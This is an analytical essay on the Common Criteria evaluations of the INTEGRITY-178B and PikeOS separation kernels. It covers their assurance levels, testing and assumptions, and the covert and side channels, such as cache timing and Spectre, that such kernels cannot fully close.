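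The developer must also make the definition available to customers, on terms no more restrictive than those for the security target. Customers can use it to find out which replacement parts are acceptable. Parts made specially to provide a security function, such as protection against physical tampering, however, need the same kinds of design evidence as the kernel.

Platform assurance was a reasonable compromise, but it gives much less confidence than the evidence for the software does. A test can show that the processor blocked a particular write, but not that it will block every such write in every internal state. Nobody has to examine the chip's circuits, so a fault that the tests don't trigger can remain hidden.

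### Development, delivery and maintenance

Several requirements concern the developer's working practices. An automated system has to record who changed what and when, and allow only authorised changes. The person who accepts a new piece of code must not be the person who wrote it. Evaluators have to confirm that the developer applies its physical and personnel security measures.

The developer must deliver the product with a digital signature or a similar cryptographic check. For RSA signatures, the Information Assurance Directorate required keys of at least 2,048 bits. The customer must receive the keys for this check through a separate channel. Otherwise an attacker who intercepted the delivery could replace both the kernel and the key, and the altered copy would pass the check. The delivery procedures must also detect someone impersonating the developer, even if the developer has sent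 nothing.

The developer must have procedures for tracking and correcting security flaws, and for sending corrections automatically to registered users. Version 2.3 of the Common Criteria, on which the profile relied, contained no requirement for maintaining assurance after an evaluation, so the team added one. During the evaluation, the developer must submit a maintenance plan that describes the kinds of changes it covers, the planned releases and the audit schedule, and identifies a qualified security analyst.

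The profile is stricter about customers who change the kernel themselves. An integrator who modifies part of the evaluated product creates a new product, which needs its own evaluation or a re-evaluation. The directorate gives the example of a new hardware-dependent module, which needs to be evaluated both on its own and in combination with the rest of the kernel, because a module that works correctly on its own may break an assumption elsewhere in the kernel.

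### Penetration testing by the NSA

The developer first has to search systematically for vulnerabilities and show that none of those it finds can be exploited in the intended environment. In an ordinary evaluation at this level, the laboratory would then do its own vulnerability analysis and penetration testing. NSA policy reserved this work for NSA personnel in high-robustness evaluations, so the team removed the laboratory's duty from the requirement and assigned it to the NSA. The NSA evaluators had to determine that the product could resist an attacker with high attack potential and check the developer's analysis of covert channels.

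Under this arrangement, people whom the developer did not pay carried out the final attack on the product. The NSA also had more experience of capable attackers than most commercial laboratories could have. But no evaluation under the profile could finish without NSA staff, and the public would learn little about their methods.

### How the evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B went

Green Hills submitted one software version, IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel, on one model of Compact PCI card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. For security purposes, the card needs only electrical power from the larger computer it plugs into. SAIC completed its work in April 2008, and the NSA finished its tests in August. NIAP issued its validation report on 1 September and stated that the result applied only to this version.

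The US scheme accredited commercial laboratories for evaluations up to EAL4, using a standard manual called the Common Evaluation Methodology. It decided case by case how to handle evaluations above that level. For INTEGRITY-178B, the evaluators combined three versions of the manual and developed substantial further methods, because some of the SKPP's requirements had no established procedure. NIAP's validators approved the new methods.

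In 2007, NIAP's validators expected some of this work to be easy. They wrote that the requirements for start-up, configuration and loading closely resembled existing ones, so a laboratory could apply existing methods to them. Other requirements in the profile had no such precedent. The final report does not describe the methods SAIC developed, and the detailed evaluation report is proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the new methods were or whether another laboratory would have applied the same ones to a competing kernel.

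NIAP supervised the work closely. Its validators examined evidence and successive drafts of SAIC's report. An oversight panel reviewed the findings and plans in detail at three points, covering the security target, the design and the tests. SAIC gave each task a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. When a task did not pass, SAIC told Green Hills what to resolve and repeated the task where necessary. Every task eventually passed, but the public report omits how many failed at first and what Green Hills had to change.

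### The tests and what they covered

Green Hills had automated all of its tests. It derived them from its written requirements, so an evaluator could trace each test back to the requirement it checks. Extra instructions in the tests recorded which parts of the kernel's code ran and which way each decision went. Green Hills used these records to ensure that the tests exercised every instruction and every branch.

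This testing is thorough, but it does not cover every possible input. Suppose a kernel function adds an offset to a buffer's start address and compares the result with the buffer's end. Two tests, one with a small offset and one with an offset slightly too large, would exercise every instruction and both branches. But they would miss the case where the offset is so large that the addition overflows and produces an address before the buffer. GNATprove would check an ordinary integer addition like this in SPARK for all possible offsets, which is the main advantage of Muen's proof over testing.

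SAIC's evaluators put the card into a chassis that supplied power and connected it to a laptop through a probe provided by Green Hills. They installed the kernel according to the customer instructions, built the product and the tests, and ran the entire suite. They also read test source code and examined all the results.

NIAP acknowledges that SAIC's additional tests were limited because Green Hills' own tests were so comprehensive. Most of the additional tests checked whether the configuration and deployment tools worked as advertised and whether they might lead an integrator into mistakes. This focus was sensible because the SKPP required little design evidence for such tools. But it also means that most of the laboratory's test evidence about the kernel itself came from tests Green Hills had designed. If Green Hills had misunderstood a requirement, the same misunderstanding could have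 affected both the code and the test.

The NSA's work was therefore the main independent test of the kernel. Its team installed the evaluated configuration and drew on the laboratory's results. The team used the same category of tools as the laboratory, and others developed inside the agency, and concluded that the kernel could resist an attacker with high attack potential. NIAP's report does not give the number of testers, the length of the tests or the attacks tried. The conclusion deserves considerable weight because it came from the NSA, but other researchers cannot examine how the agency reached it. NIAP also states that its report is not an endorsement of the product by any US government agency.

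### Code that the evaluation left out

The board support package, which connects the kernel to the other hardware on a card, can affect the whole kernel. Green Hills or the customer can supply this package, but the evaluated configuration used one from Green Hills. A customer who writes a new package, even for a very similar card, therefore has a system that neither SAIC nor the NSA tested.

The other is driver code that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where a flaw could defeat the separation of every partition. The evaluated configuration contained no such drivers, but NIAP allowed Green Hills to develop restricted ones as maintenance changes, following procedures in its maintenance plan. The NSA's penetration tests did not cover these drivers, so confidence in them depends on those procedures.

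The evaluation also assumed physical protection, trustworthy staff and a trained person to write the configuration. None of these is unusual for a military system, but a buyer in another industry would have to arrange them before relying on the result.

### The second certification

In a press release on 7 March 2011, Green Hills Software (2011) announced that NIAP had certified version 4 of INTEGRITY-178B under the same profile. According to the company, the new version supported applications written for the ARINC 653 avionics interface or in C, C++ and Ada. It also provided an environment for a file system and a simple network stack. A fuller network stack and other services were available as "layered options".

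The company's headline presents networking and file system support as features of the certified version, but the announcement does not specify the boundary of the evaluated product. Software that runs in a partition on top of a certified kernel is not automatically part of that product, so a buyer would have to check the new security target before assuming that the evaluators had examined the network stack. A flaw in the network stack could let an attacker take over its partition, even if the kernel kept the attacker out of the others.

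The announcement also lists aircraft and spacecraft that use INTEGRITY-178B, including the F-35, the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A380. The list shows that the kernel was widely used in demanding systems, but not that each aircraft ran an evaluated version on evaluated hardware, because the 2008 result applied to one card and many of the projects had begun long before it.

A second evaluation under the same profile is still useful evidence, because Green Hills had to satisfy the requirements again for a later version of the product. The company does not report how much of the first evaluation's evidence it could reuse.

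Neither Green Hills nor NIAP gives a price for either evaluation. The laboratory's fee would have been only part of the expense, because Green Hills also had to produce the designs, proofs and tests. It may have needed some of these for aviation safety certification anyway.

The duration is just as uncertain. The NSA finished its tests in August 2008, about fourteen months after the final profile was published in June 2007. But earlier drafts had circulated widely, according to Levin and colleagues, so Green Hills could have started preparing its evidence well before publication. NIAP's report gives no starting date for SAIC's work. The only clear interval is the four months between SAIC's completion and the end of the NSA's tests, and that may include time spent waiting.

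### Did INTEGRITY-178B reach EAL6+?

Green Hills describes both certifications as "EAL6+", and NIAP listed the product the same way. But NIAP's own validation report for the 2008 evaluation states that the product does not technically satisfy any EAL. This inconsistency dates back to the writing of the SKPP.

In 2006, Nguyen and colleagues still described the profile's target as EAL6 with additions. Early drafts discussed claiming this level, but the team dropped the idea because it had added many requirements of its own and the NSA had not approved any analysis showing that the result was a legitimate extension of EAL6. The final text says explicitly that the profile claims no EAL. One mention of EAL6+ remained in the explanation of an assumption about covert channels; Levin and colleagues call this an editorial oversight.

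To satisfy EAL6 or EAL6+, a product has to meet all 25 components in the EAL6 package or stricter ones from the standard. But the SKPP replaces nine of the 25 with its own versions, which cover delivery, the interface specification, both levels of design, the source code, the structure of the code, administrator guidance, covert channels and vulnerability analysis.

Many of the replacements are at least as demanding as the originals. For example, the SKPP requires a formal interface specification in addition to a semiformal one. Others are harder to compare. The team required a search for covert channels only between partitions, not between subjects inside the same partition. It also moved penetration testing from the laboratory to the NSA, which probably made the tests harder to pass, but the Common Criteria contain no rule for comparing the two. Someone has to judge whether these changes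 together amount to EAL6 or more.

After NIAP listed INTEGRITY-178B as EAL6+, the profile's team asked NIAP to explain. NIAP replied in December 2008 that Green Hills' security target "covers the intent of all EAL6 and some EAL7 requirements." NIAP therefore treated High Robustness as equivalent to EAL6 with additions.

Levin and colleagues objected that this reply did not explain how NIAP reached its conclusion. Neither Green Hills' security target nor the evaluation report on it claimed an EAL, and the Common Criteria community had never stated how a profile's own requirements translate into one. Without such a rule, another official could reach a different answer from the same documents. NIAP could have answered the objection by publishing a comparison of the nine replaced components with the originals, but in its reply, as the team reports it, NIAP referred only to their intent.

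The objection is correct about the formal result. INTEGRITY-178B achieved High Robustness under the SKPP, and "EAL6+" was NIAP's estimate of the corresponding level. That informal estimate is plausible because Green Hills supplied a formal policy model, tests down to the source code and evidence about start-up and hardware, some of which goes beyond EAL6.

Countries in the Common Criteria agreement agreed to recognise one another's results only up to EAL4, so foreign governments had no obligation to accept either description. Nine of the requirements INTEGRITY-178B met differed from those in EAL6, and eleven more had no counterpart there, so the label "EAL6+" can also mislead buyers into thinking it met the same requirements as another product with that label.

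## How PikeOS was evaluated in Germany

The laboratory atsec checked the PikeOS kernel against every component in the EAL5 package, and BSI confirmed that it passed each one. Its "EAL5+" rating is therefore a formal result rather than an estimate, which avoids the confusion there was over INTEGRITY-178B's level. However, SYSGO wrote its own security requirements, and the evaluated product includes no hardware.

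### The certificates since 2018

BSI has issued at least four certificates for PikeOS since 2018, all after evaluations by atsec.

| PikeOS version | Date of certificate | Level | Processors | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2.2 | 10 December 2018 | EAL3+ | 64-bit x86, ARMv7, ARMv8 | 9 December 2023 |
| 4.2.4 | 7 March 2022 | EAL3+ | 64-bit x86, ARMv7, ARMv8 | 6 March 2027 |
| 5.1.3 | 20 September 2022 | EAL5+ | 64-bit x86, ARMv8, PowerPC | 19 September 2027 |
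| 5.1.3 for NXP processors | 18 September 2023 | EAL5+ | NXP LS1023A and LS1043A (ARMv8) | 17 September 2028 |

BSI (2018) lists four security functions for version 4.2.2, and version 5.1.3 has the same four. For both versions, BSI states that a malicious unprivileged application cannot harm the kernel or the applications in other partitions. The main difference is that for version 5.1.3, atsec also had the source code and a semiformal design as evidence, and it assumed a much more capable attacker.

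BSI (2022) reused some of the 2018 results when it certified version 4.2.4, about six months before the first EAL5+ certificate. SYSGO does not seem to have obtained another certificate since 2023. Its *Security Certification* still lists version 5.1.3 as the certified kernel, and atsec's *common criteria certificates* include no PikeOS evaluation between late February and September 2026.

### The five additions to EAL5

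The plus sign in "EAL5+" stands for five components. Four each replace a weaker requirement in the EAL5 package, and the fifth, ALC_FLR.3, belongs to a family that no EAL includes.

| Component | What plain EAL5 requires | What SYSGO had to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| ADV_IMP.2 | A mapping between the design and a sample of the source code | A mapping between the design and all of the source code |
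| ALC_CMC.5 | Automated control of changes to the product | Also an automatic way to find everything a change affects, and acceptance of new code by someone other than its author |
| ALC_DVS.2 | A description of the security measures at the development sites | Also a justification that these measures are sufficient |
| ALC_FLR.3 | Nothing | Procedures for correcting flaws and automatically sending corrections to registered users |
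| AVA_VAN.5 | Resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential | Resistance to attackers with high attack potential |

In version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, which BSI used, EAL6 includes all of these requirements except ALC_FLR.3. But it has six further requirements that PikeOS did not have to meet, including minimal internal complexity, a rigorous demonstration that the tests cover every interface completely, and the formal policy model for which researchers had written their Isabelle/HOL specification.

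AVA_VAN.5 matters most to a buyer who expects attacks. The evaluators study the architecture, the interface specification, the design and the source code, and list possible flaws. For example, they might suspect that the system software accepts messages too long for the memory it has set aside. They then write programs that try to exploit these flaws.

SYSGO's *Common Criteria*, a page for customers, describes the result as partly "EAL7-level vulnerability resistance". This is fair, because EAL7 also requires AVA_VAN.5. SYSGO also says the result proves that only attackers with more than "High" attack potential could breach PikeOS in practice. That claim is too strong, because atsec could not try every attack, though it found none that succeeded. SYSGO includes secure boot among the functions that withstand such attackers, but BSI does not list it among the evaluated functions, notes that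 PikeOS contains no cryptographic mechanisms, and assumes that the boot loader works correctly.

### Requirements written by the developer

BSI's certificate lists "PP Conformance: None", so SYSGO did not have to satisfy a protection profile. It chose for itself which threats PikeOS should counter, which functions should counter them, and what the surrounding system had to provide.

SYSGO chose all of its functional requirements from the catalogue in Part 2 of the Common Criteria, which provides standard wording, and filled in the details itself. The requirements include rules for access to memory, files, communication ports, interrupts, processor cores and board-specific services, and for messages and events between programs.

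The laboratory checks that a security target is consistent and that the listed functions and assumptions are enough to counter the listed threats, but not whether a buyer faces other threats. Because SYSGO wrote its own security target, it did not have to include the hardware or supply a formal policy model, both of which the SKPP would have required. A buyer therefore cannot assume that PikeOS and another kernel at EAL5+ satisfy the same functional requirements.

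The target lists four security functions, which rest on the mechanisms described earlier:

- **Separation in space.** PikeOS gives each partition its own memory and a set of processor cores.
- **Separation in time.** Each partition gets a fixed amount of time on each core.
- **Communication.** Partitions can exchange data only through objects such as ports, with the access rights in the configuration data.
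- **Management.** An unprivileged application can manage only the tasks and threads in its own partition. In the earlier example, Linux cannot stop the filter's task, whereas a privileged application may be able to.

### SYSGO's own tests

SYSGO automated most of its tests. Its test system compiles a test together with the kernel, chooses a suitable board, restarts it, loads the software over the network and collects the result. An identifier links each detailed requirement to the tests that check it. The tests usually cover every error code a function can return. For some requirements, SYSGO inspected the source code or the user documentation instead.

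SYSGO ran the tests on a PC with an Intel i7 processor and on two NXP boards, one with a PowerPC processor and one with an ARMv8 processor. It measured coverage with a version of the kernel that had extra code to record which functions, statements and conditions the tests exercised. Coverage was close to 100%, but as with Green Hills' tests, this does not mean that SYSGO tried every possible input.

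Between 0% and 2.2% of the tests failed, depending on the board and the group of tests. atsec examined the failures and confirmed that none affected the evaluated functions. This is plausible, because the tests may also cover features outside the security claims. But BSI does not identify the failed tests, so a buyer has to accept atsec's judgement or ask SYSGO for details.

### Independent tests of the configuration

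On 26 January 2021, atsec and BSI remotely observed SYSGO's tests of a preliminary version. From June to September 2021, atsec tested the final version in its own laboratory, using a test system that SYSGO provided. atsec completed the evaluation on 13 September 2022.

atsec repeated the developer's four main groups of tests and added its own. It found no relevant gaps in SYSGO's tests of most interfaces, so it concentrated on the configuration interface. This is where PikeOS reads the Virtual Machine Initialization Table.

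SYSGO's test software normally checks the configuration data while building a system. The evaluators modified the software to skip these checks, so that faulty data would reach PikeOS itself. They tried manipulated partition definitions, references to invalid memory, and different ways of combining local and global configuration data. PikeOS passed all these tests.

The table was a sensible target because one bad entry could undermine the separation of every partition. The tests show how PikeOS handles malformed data, but they do not check whether the configuration matches what the integrator wants.

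### The penetration tests

atsec then tested the possible flaws from its vulnerability analysis. It attacked PikeOS only through interfaces that applications can use, which BSI considered sufficient for checking them.

Applications normally call PikeOS through libraries that put requests into the correct form. For some tests, the evaluators bypassed these libraries, as an attacker would. They wrote messages to the system software by hand, including malformed ones (fuzzing). They also executed the processor's system call instruction directly, to see how the kernel handled call numbers that the libraries would never send. No attack within the range of high attack potential succeeded. This result assumes that the customer applies all the measures SYSGO requires.

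atsec ran these tests only on a PowerPC system. It then gave the test code to SYSGO, which ran it on x86, ARMv8 and PowerPC and returned the logs for inspection. atsec justified this by pointing out that all but one of the tests were independent of the processor. Still, the evaluated product includes processor-specific code for each family, and a flaw in the x86 code would not appear on a PowerPC board. For x86, the evidence from penetration tests therefore depends on SYSGO having run the tests correctly and returned complete logs. Nothing suggests that it did otherwise, but the developer had an obvious interest in the outcome. A repeat by atsec on an ordinary PC would have removed this weakness at little cost.

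### What isolation from malicious applications depends on

BSI's statement about malicious applications applies only to unprivileged ones. It also depends on the assumptions in SYSGO's security target, including those described earlier about page tables and DMA. The following table shows how isolation could fail in the example with Linux and the filter if other assumptions were false.

| Assumption | Possible failure if it is false |
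|---|---|
| The integrator has approved all privileged programs, and they do not violate the policy | A kernel-level driver could give Linux access to the filter's memory |
| The processor allows PikeOS to remove old register contents when it switches partitions | Part of the filter's secret key could remain in a register when Linux starts its turn |
| The hardware starts with known values for security settings | PikeOS could begin in an insecure state |
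| The firmware and boot loader work correctly and have no hidden effects on security | Faulty firmware could change the kernel or its page tables |
| PikeOS has exclusive control of the resources it uses | A second controller on the board could write to the filter's memory |
| The integrator and operators are trustworthy and qualified | Someone could give the Linux partition a dangerous privilege |
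| The surroundings provide enough physical protection | A thief could attach equipment that reads the memory |

The requirement for exclusive control can be hard to meet on a PC. x86 processors have a "system management mode", in which firmware can interrupt the operating system and run its own code. SYSGO requires hardware that either switches off such modes or provides a way to control them. The integrator has to confirm that a particular machine does this.

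Even if every assumption is true, PikeOS cannot guarantee that no information leaks through side channels or covert channels, because the hardware is imperfect. BSI notes this limit and leaves the integrator to judge the remaining risk.

The boundary of the evaluated product explains many of these assumptions. It contains the microkernel, its processor-specific code and the PikeOS system software. It excludes:

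- the platform support package, which adapts PikeOS to a particular board
- every driver that runs inside the kernel
- extensions to the system software
- the processor, the board, the firmware and the boot loader
- the integrator's privileged programs, and the ordinary applications in the partitions

A PikeOS system cannot run without some of these parts, so every real product contains security-critical components that the 2022 evaluation did not examine. PikeOS is certified only as a component, and a product built on it needs its own evaluation to be certified. SYSGO sells the evidence from the 2022 evaluation as a "certification kit" that customers can use for this. An extended version, for the laboratory and the government authority, adds the full design specification and the source code.

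### The certificate for NXP processors

The 2023 certificate includes some of the missing parts. BSI (2023) lists the same ARMv8 microkernel and system software as in 2022, with identical checksums. SYSGO added the platform support package for NXP's LS1023A and LS1043A processors, a hypervisor driver that lets PikeOS use the processor's virtualisation features, and a driver that manages the clocks. All three run with the same privileges as the kernel, so a flaw in any of them could break the separation. The product also includes a network driver, which runs in an ordinary partition and performs no security function.

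atsec reused results from 2022 and concentrated on the new parts. It repeated most of SYSGO's tests and wrote new penetration tests for the hypervisor driver. This time it ran the penetration tests itself on the LS1043A. It did not test the LS1023A, which is almost identical but has two cores instead of four. No attack with high attack potential succeeded.

This evaluation is much more useful than the first for a customer who uses one of these processors, because it covers the board-specific code and nobody has to rely on SYSGO for the ARM penetration test results. But it applies to only two processors, and atsec still assumed that the hardware and firmware worked correctly. The network driver was active only during its own tests, so the other tests did not show how the system behaves while it is running.

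The second evaluation ended on 1 September 2023, almost a year after the first, even though the kernel and system software had not changed. An integrator who needs a certificate for another board may have to allow about as long.

### Why other countries recognise only part of the result

Two international agreements determine how far other governments must accept a German certificate. Under the European agreement, SOGIS-MRA, members recognise results up to EAL4. They recognise higher levels only for smartcards and similar devices and for hardware devices with "security boxes", neither of which includes separation kernels. Under the worldwide agreement, the CCRA, members recognise results up to EAL2, plus requirements for correcting flaws. The CCRA also covers certificates based on protection profiles that an international technical community has developed, but SYSGO did not use such a profile.

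The PikeOS evaluation contained eleven components above the European recognition limit, including AVA_VAN.5. The other members recognise the corresponding EAL4 components instead. A French authority, for example, has to accept that PikeOS resists an attacker with enhanced-basic attack potential, but not that it resists one with high attack potential. A CCRA member outside Europe has to accept only that it resists an attacker with basic attack potential.

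BSI does not explain why the limits are so low. One likely reason is that higher-level evaluations depend more on national methods and the skill of the laboratory. The shared evaluation manual did not fully cover the components beyond EAL5, so atsec also followed guidance from BSI. Another government may not know whether its own laboratories would have reached the same verdict.

The recognition limits greatly reduce the higher level's formal value abroad. SOGIS members already recognised all of the 2018 certificate, which was at EAL3+, so raising PikeOS to EAL5+ gained SYSGO one more recognised level in Europe and none under the CCRA. Governments may still study the additional evidence, and SYSGO's extended certification kit includes the design and source code they would need.

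The European Union's new certification scheme, the EUCC, should make recognition easier within the EU. Kernkonzept, which makes the separation kernel L4Re, expects the scheme to remove the need for national recognition procedures there. All four PikeOS certificates predate it. BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-04-0003* (2026) gives L4Re the assurance level "High", but its vulnerability assessment, AVA_VAN.3, covers only attackers with enhanced-basic potential. PikeOS passed a more demanding assessment. Recognition of L4Re's certificate under the CCRA is still limited to EAL2.

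### Comparison with INTEGRITY-178B

The US evaluation provides stronger evidence about a kernel and its hardware as a whole. It included formal proofs, and NSA staff carried out the penetration tests. The German evaluation is more recent and covers more types of processor, and BSI published more detail about the tests. Both evaluations concluded that the kernel tested resists attackers with high attack potential. However, neither government has published how much time the testers spent, so the two kernels may not have withstood equally difficult attacks.

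| | INTEGRITY-178B, 2008 | PikeOS 5.1.3, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | US government profile (SKPP) | SYSGO's own security target |
| Scope | Kernel, board support package and hardware; no device drivers | Microkernel, processor-specific code and system software; no board support or kernel-level drivers |
| Formal evidence | Formal policy model and interface specification, with proofs in ACL2 | None required; semiformal design |
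| Hardware | One card with a PowerPC 750CXe, inside the evaluated product | 64-bit x86, ARMv8 and PowerPC, outside the evaluated product |
| Functional tests | Green Hills; SAIC repeated them and added a few | SYSGO; atsec repeated them and added tests of the configuration interface |
| Penetration tests | NSA, on the evaluated configuration | atsec on PowerPC; SYSGO reran them on all three processor families |
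| Result | High Robustness; technically no EAL | EAL5+ |
| Validity | Validation report of 1 September 2008, for one version on one card | 20 September 2022 to 19 September 2027, for one version |

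## What shared hardware still leaks

Programs in separate partitions still share a processor, and one program's speed depends partly on what the processor has just done for the others. A program can therefore learn something about programs in other partitions by timing its own work, even if every page table is correct and the policy contains no mistakes. The two certified kernels and Muen all have this problem.

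### Storage channels and timing channels

In a *covert channel*, the sender and the receiver cooperate. The full message queue in the ARINC 653 example is a *storage channel*, because one program changes a stored value and the other reads the result as an error code. In a *timing channel*, the receiver measures how long something takes. In a *side channel*, the victim gives away information through its normal work, without cooperating. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) treats the covert channel as the worst case for how fast information can leak, because both ends are trying to make it work.

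Analysts have had more success with storage channels than with timing channels, since they can list the values a program may change or read and then prove properties of them. For seL4, researchers proved that no machine state the kernel touches can serve as a storage channel. The GWV theorem also addresses storage channels, but it has no term for how long a step takes, so a kernel could satisfy it and still have timing channels.

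### Caches, buses and interrupts

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose an attacker controls both Linux and the network driver in the earlier three-partition example. The driver's data is in the cache when its turn ends. Linux then uses either a lot of memory, which pushes the driver's data out, or very little. When the driver runs again, its data is slow to read in the first case and fast in the second, so the driver has received one bit from Linux.

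The filter runs between the two, and its own use of the cache blurs the signal. But the filter cannot inspect the message, so a hacked driver is no longer limited to the packets the filter has approved.

A cache side channel works in much the same way. If an encryption program reads different parts of memory depending on its key, its use of the cache depends on the key too. Ge and colleagues cite attacks that used the large cache shared between cores to extract encryption keys from programs running on other cores.

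Other hardware can carry signals as well:

- **Address translations and branch prediction.** Each core stores recent address translations and a record of which way a program's decisions usually go. Both affect the speed of the next program.
- **The memory bus.** A sender can use a lot of the bus's capacity or a little, and the receiver notices how much is left. This works only while the two run at the same time on different cores. Ge and colleagues knew of no practical side-channel attack of this kind.
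- **Interrupts.** A sender can arrange for a device's interrupts to arrive during the receiver's turn, which could signal a few bits per switch. Muen is probably open to this, because its kernel briefly stops the running subject to record an interrupt meant for another.
- **The kernel.** Partitions that share one copy of the kernel's code also share its traces in the cache, which can reveal what the previous program asked the kernel to do.

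### The SKPP's covert channel requirement

The SKPP component AVA_CCA_EXP.2 required the developer to search systematically for covert channels between partitions. For each channel it found, the developer had to describe the worst way to exploit it and estimate its capacity under worst-case assumptions. The developer also had to document the search procedure, the assumptions and how it made the estimates. NSA evaluators then checked the results and tested a selection of them.

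The objective behind the component refers to "covert channel mitigation metrics", but the component itself sets no maximum capacity, so a kernel could apparently pass even if it had covert channels that the developer had found and measured.

The Information Assurance Directorate dealt with the remaining channels through an assumption called A.COVERT_CHANNELS. If the kernel has covert channels, every program on it must have "assurance sufficient to outweigh the risk" that it will use them to violate the policy. The directorate explained that the profile allows storage and timing channels, and that any program can use them to break the policy. An owner who cannot tolerate that should run only programs with enough assurance evidence, from a Common Criteria evaluation or another source. For the threats the profile was meant to address, the directorate wanted these programs to have the same assurance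 as the kernel itself, a level no ordinary Linux system would meet.

### What the certification documents promise

INTEGRITY-178B's security target contains the same assumption. NIAP's validators add that the kernel can eliminate most covert channels and reduce the others to "below any desired bandwidth", though this reduces performance. The administrator's guide gives only an overview of how the settings affect channel capacity, so customers who need a particular numerical limit have to do further analysis. Green Hills had written a report with most of the necessary information, but did not normally give it to customers. The company confirmed that it would support more detailed analysis under contract.

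BSI starts from the opposite assumption, that unprivileged applications on PikeOS "may be malicious". But it does not claim that PikeOS stops every side or covert channel. It leaves the integrator to judge and handle the remaining risk, and its report does not give the capacity of any channel. BSI's hardware requirements deal with leftover register contents but do not mention caches.

Rueegsegger and Buerki write that in Muen, careful assignment of resources can largely eliminate storage channels, but an integrator can often only limit timing channels.

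This limits what a buyer can claim about isolating code supplied by people who distrust one another. The PikeOS certificate supports the claim that a hostile partition cannot damage another partition or read its memory directly, but not the claim that no secret can leak. For INTEGRITY-178B, the assumption excludes hostile code from any system whose owner cannot tolerate a leak through the remaining channels. The US wording is stricter for the buyer but clearer about what the kernel cannot do alone.

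### How much a slow channel can carry

Whether a leak matters depends on its speed and on the size of the secret. In the earlier example, Linux and the driver each get one turn in every 10 ms frame. If Linux can send one bit per frame, the channel carries 100 bits a second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 2.56 seconds, and sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2,500 years.

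The integrator can slow the channel by lengthening the frame or by adding noise. Let *T* be the length of the frame in seconds and *p* the fraction of bits that arrive wrong. For random, independent errors, information theory gives the highest rate at which the sender can still communicate reliably:

```
rate = (1 − H(p)) / T

H(p) = −p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)
```

If a quarter of the bits are wrong, *H* is about 0.81, so the channel keeps only 19% of its capacity. At *p* = 0.5 the receiver can do no better than guessing, and the capacity is zero. The table's last column shows how long an honest packet waits for the driver, as in the original example, if all turns grow in proportion to the frame.

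| Frame | Wrong bits | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte | Packet delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | none | 100 | 2.56 s | 2,500 years | 2–7 ms |
| 100 ms | none | 10 | 25.6 s | 25,000 years | 20–70 ms |
| 1 s | none | 1 | 4.3 minutes | 250,000 years | 0.2–0.7 s |
| 10 ms | 25% | 19 | 14 s | 13,000 years | 2–7 ms |
| 10 ms | 40% | 2.9 | 88 s | 87,000 years | 2–7 ms |
| 1 s | 40% | 0.029 | 2.4 hours | 8.7 million years | 0.2–0.7 s |

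Slower switching delays responses. A delay of 0.7 seconds would make a system useless for telephone calls or aircraft controls. Noise uses processor time because something has to keep disturbing the cache, which also slows programs that aren't leaking data.

Even the slowest channel in the table leaks a 256-bit key in about two and a half hours. If the integrator also replaced the key every hour, the attacker would get at most about 105 bits of each key. Slowing a channel without such a measure protects large files far better than it protects keys.

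The figures for a terabyte depend heavily on the assumption of one bit per frame. A receiver that could distinguish sixteen levels of cache use would get four bits per frame, which reduces 2,500 years to about 630. Programs on different cores do not have to wait for a switch. At a million bits a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would take 93 days to transfer the terabyte.

### Speculative execution

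A modern processor may guess the result of a test in a program and carry on before the result is known, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards what it computed, but the data it loaded may stay in the cache, where a timing channel can reveal something about it. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in January 2018, use this effect. In Meltdown, a program speculatively reads memory that its page tables mark as forbidden. In Spectre, the attacker gets a victim program to access its own secrets speculatively.

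Muen's developers concluded that Meltdown could not affect their kernel. The attack works only if the forbidden memory is mapped in the attacker's page tables, and on Muen the processor switches to a different memory layout whenever it enters the kernel. A Linux guest running on Muen still has to protect its own kernel from its own programs.

*Impact of Spectre* (Rueegsegger, 2018) identified one place in the release version of the Muen kernel that was vulnerable to Spectre, the check on the event number that a subject supplies. This is the same kind of test as `if R in Subject` in the earlier SPARK example. The processor could proceed as if the number were in range and read past the end of the table before the test had finished. The proof of absence of run-time errors does not rule this out, because it does not cover operations that the processor runs speculatively and then discards.

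The developers added a mask that filters out invalid numbers. They thought an attacker could very probably have triggered the flaw, but did not test this. The flaw mainly put at risk the saved registers of other subjects on the same core, because Muen's kernel has no access to the subjects' memory.

Attacks from one subject on another also remained possible, though the fixed schedule and restricted channels made them harder. Rueegsegger called it "very unsatisfactory" that one subject could influence another's speculative execution. A separation kernel is supposed to isolate subjects regardless of the code they contain, but the victim's safety depended partly on its own code.

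seL4's proof of functional correctness did not prevent the problem either. Version 9.0.0, released by seL4 (2018) in April of that year, added protection against both attacks on x86 processors. Arm's *Cache Speculation Side-channels* (2018) recommends clearing the branch predictor whenever the processor crosses a trust boundary. For the variant that affected Muen, developers have to find the vulnerable places in their code, and Arm expected that work to continue.

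Researchers also continued to discover new flaws. In April 2024, Microsoft added one in Intel processors, called Branch History Injection, to its guidance on this class of attack. Green Hills' covert channel analysis for the 2008 evaluation predates all of these attacks, so it cannot rule them out on its PowerPC card, though this doesn't show that the card is vulnerable.

### Taking away the clock or sharing less

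By default, Muen gives its subjects a clock that advances only about once per millisecond, which is much too coarse to time a single memory access. But a device or a cooperating program on another core may provide a finer clock. Ge and colleagues think denying attackers access to real time is infeasible except in extremely constrained systems.

Another approach is to give each partition its own core, so that partitions no longer share the small caches and predictors inside a core. But the cores still share the last-level cache and the memory bus. Ge and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to close the bus channel on 2018 hardware. To confine a malicious program completely, they therefore required that only one security domain run at a time on the whole machine, which gives up much of the benefit of multiple cores.

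Some processor flaws also leak data between cores. Intel's *Guidance for System Administrators to Mitigate Transient Execution Side Channel Issues* describes one that may let code on any core infer values from special registers, including those read by the processor's random-number instructions. Programs often use random numbers to create cryptographic keys.

### Time protection

Ge and colleagues propose that kernels provide *time protection*, by analogy with memory protection. To do this, the kernel has to clear or divide every piece of shared hardware that could affect timing. They built a version of this for seL4.

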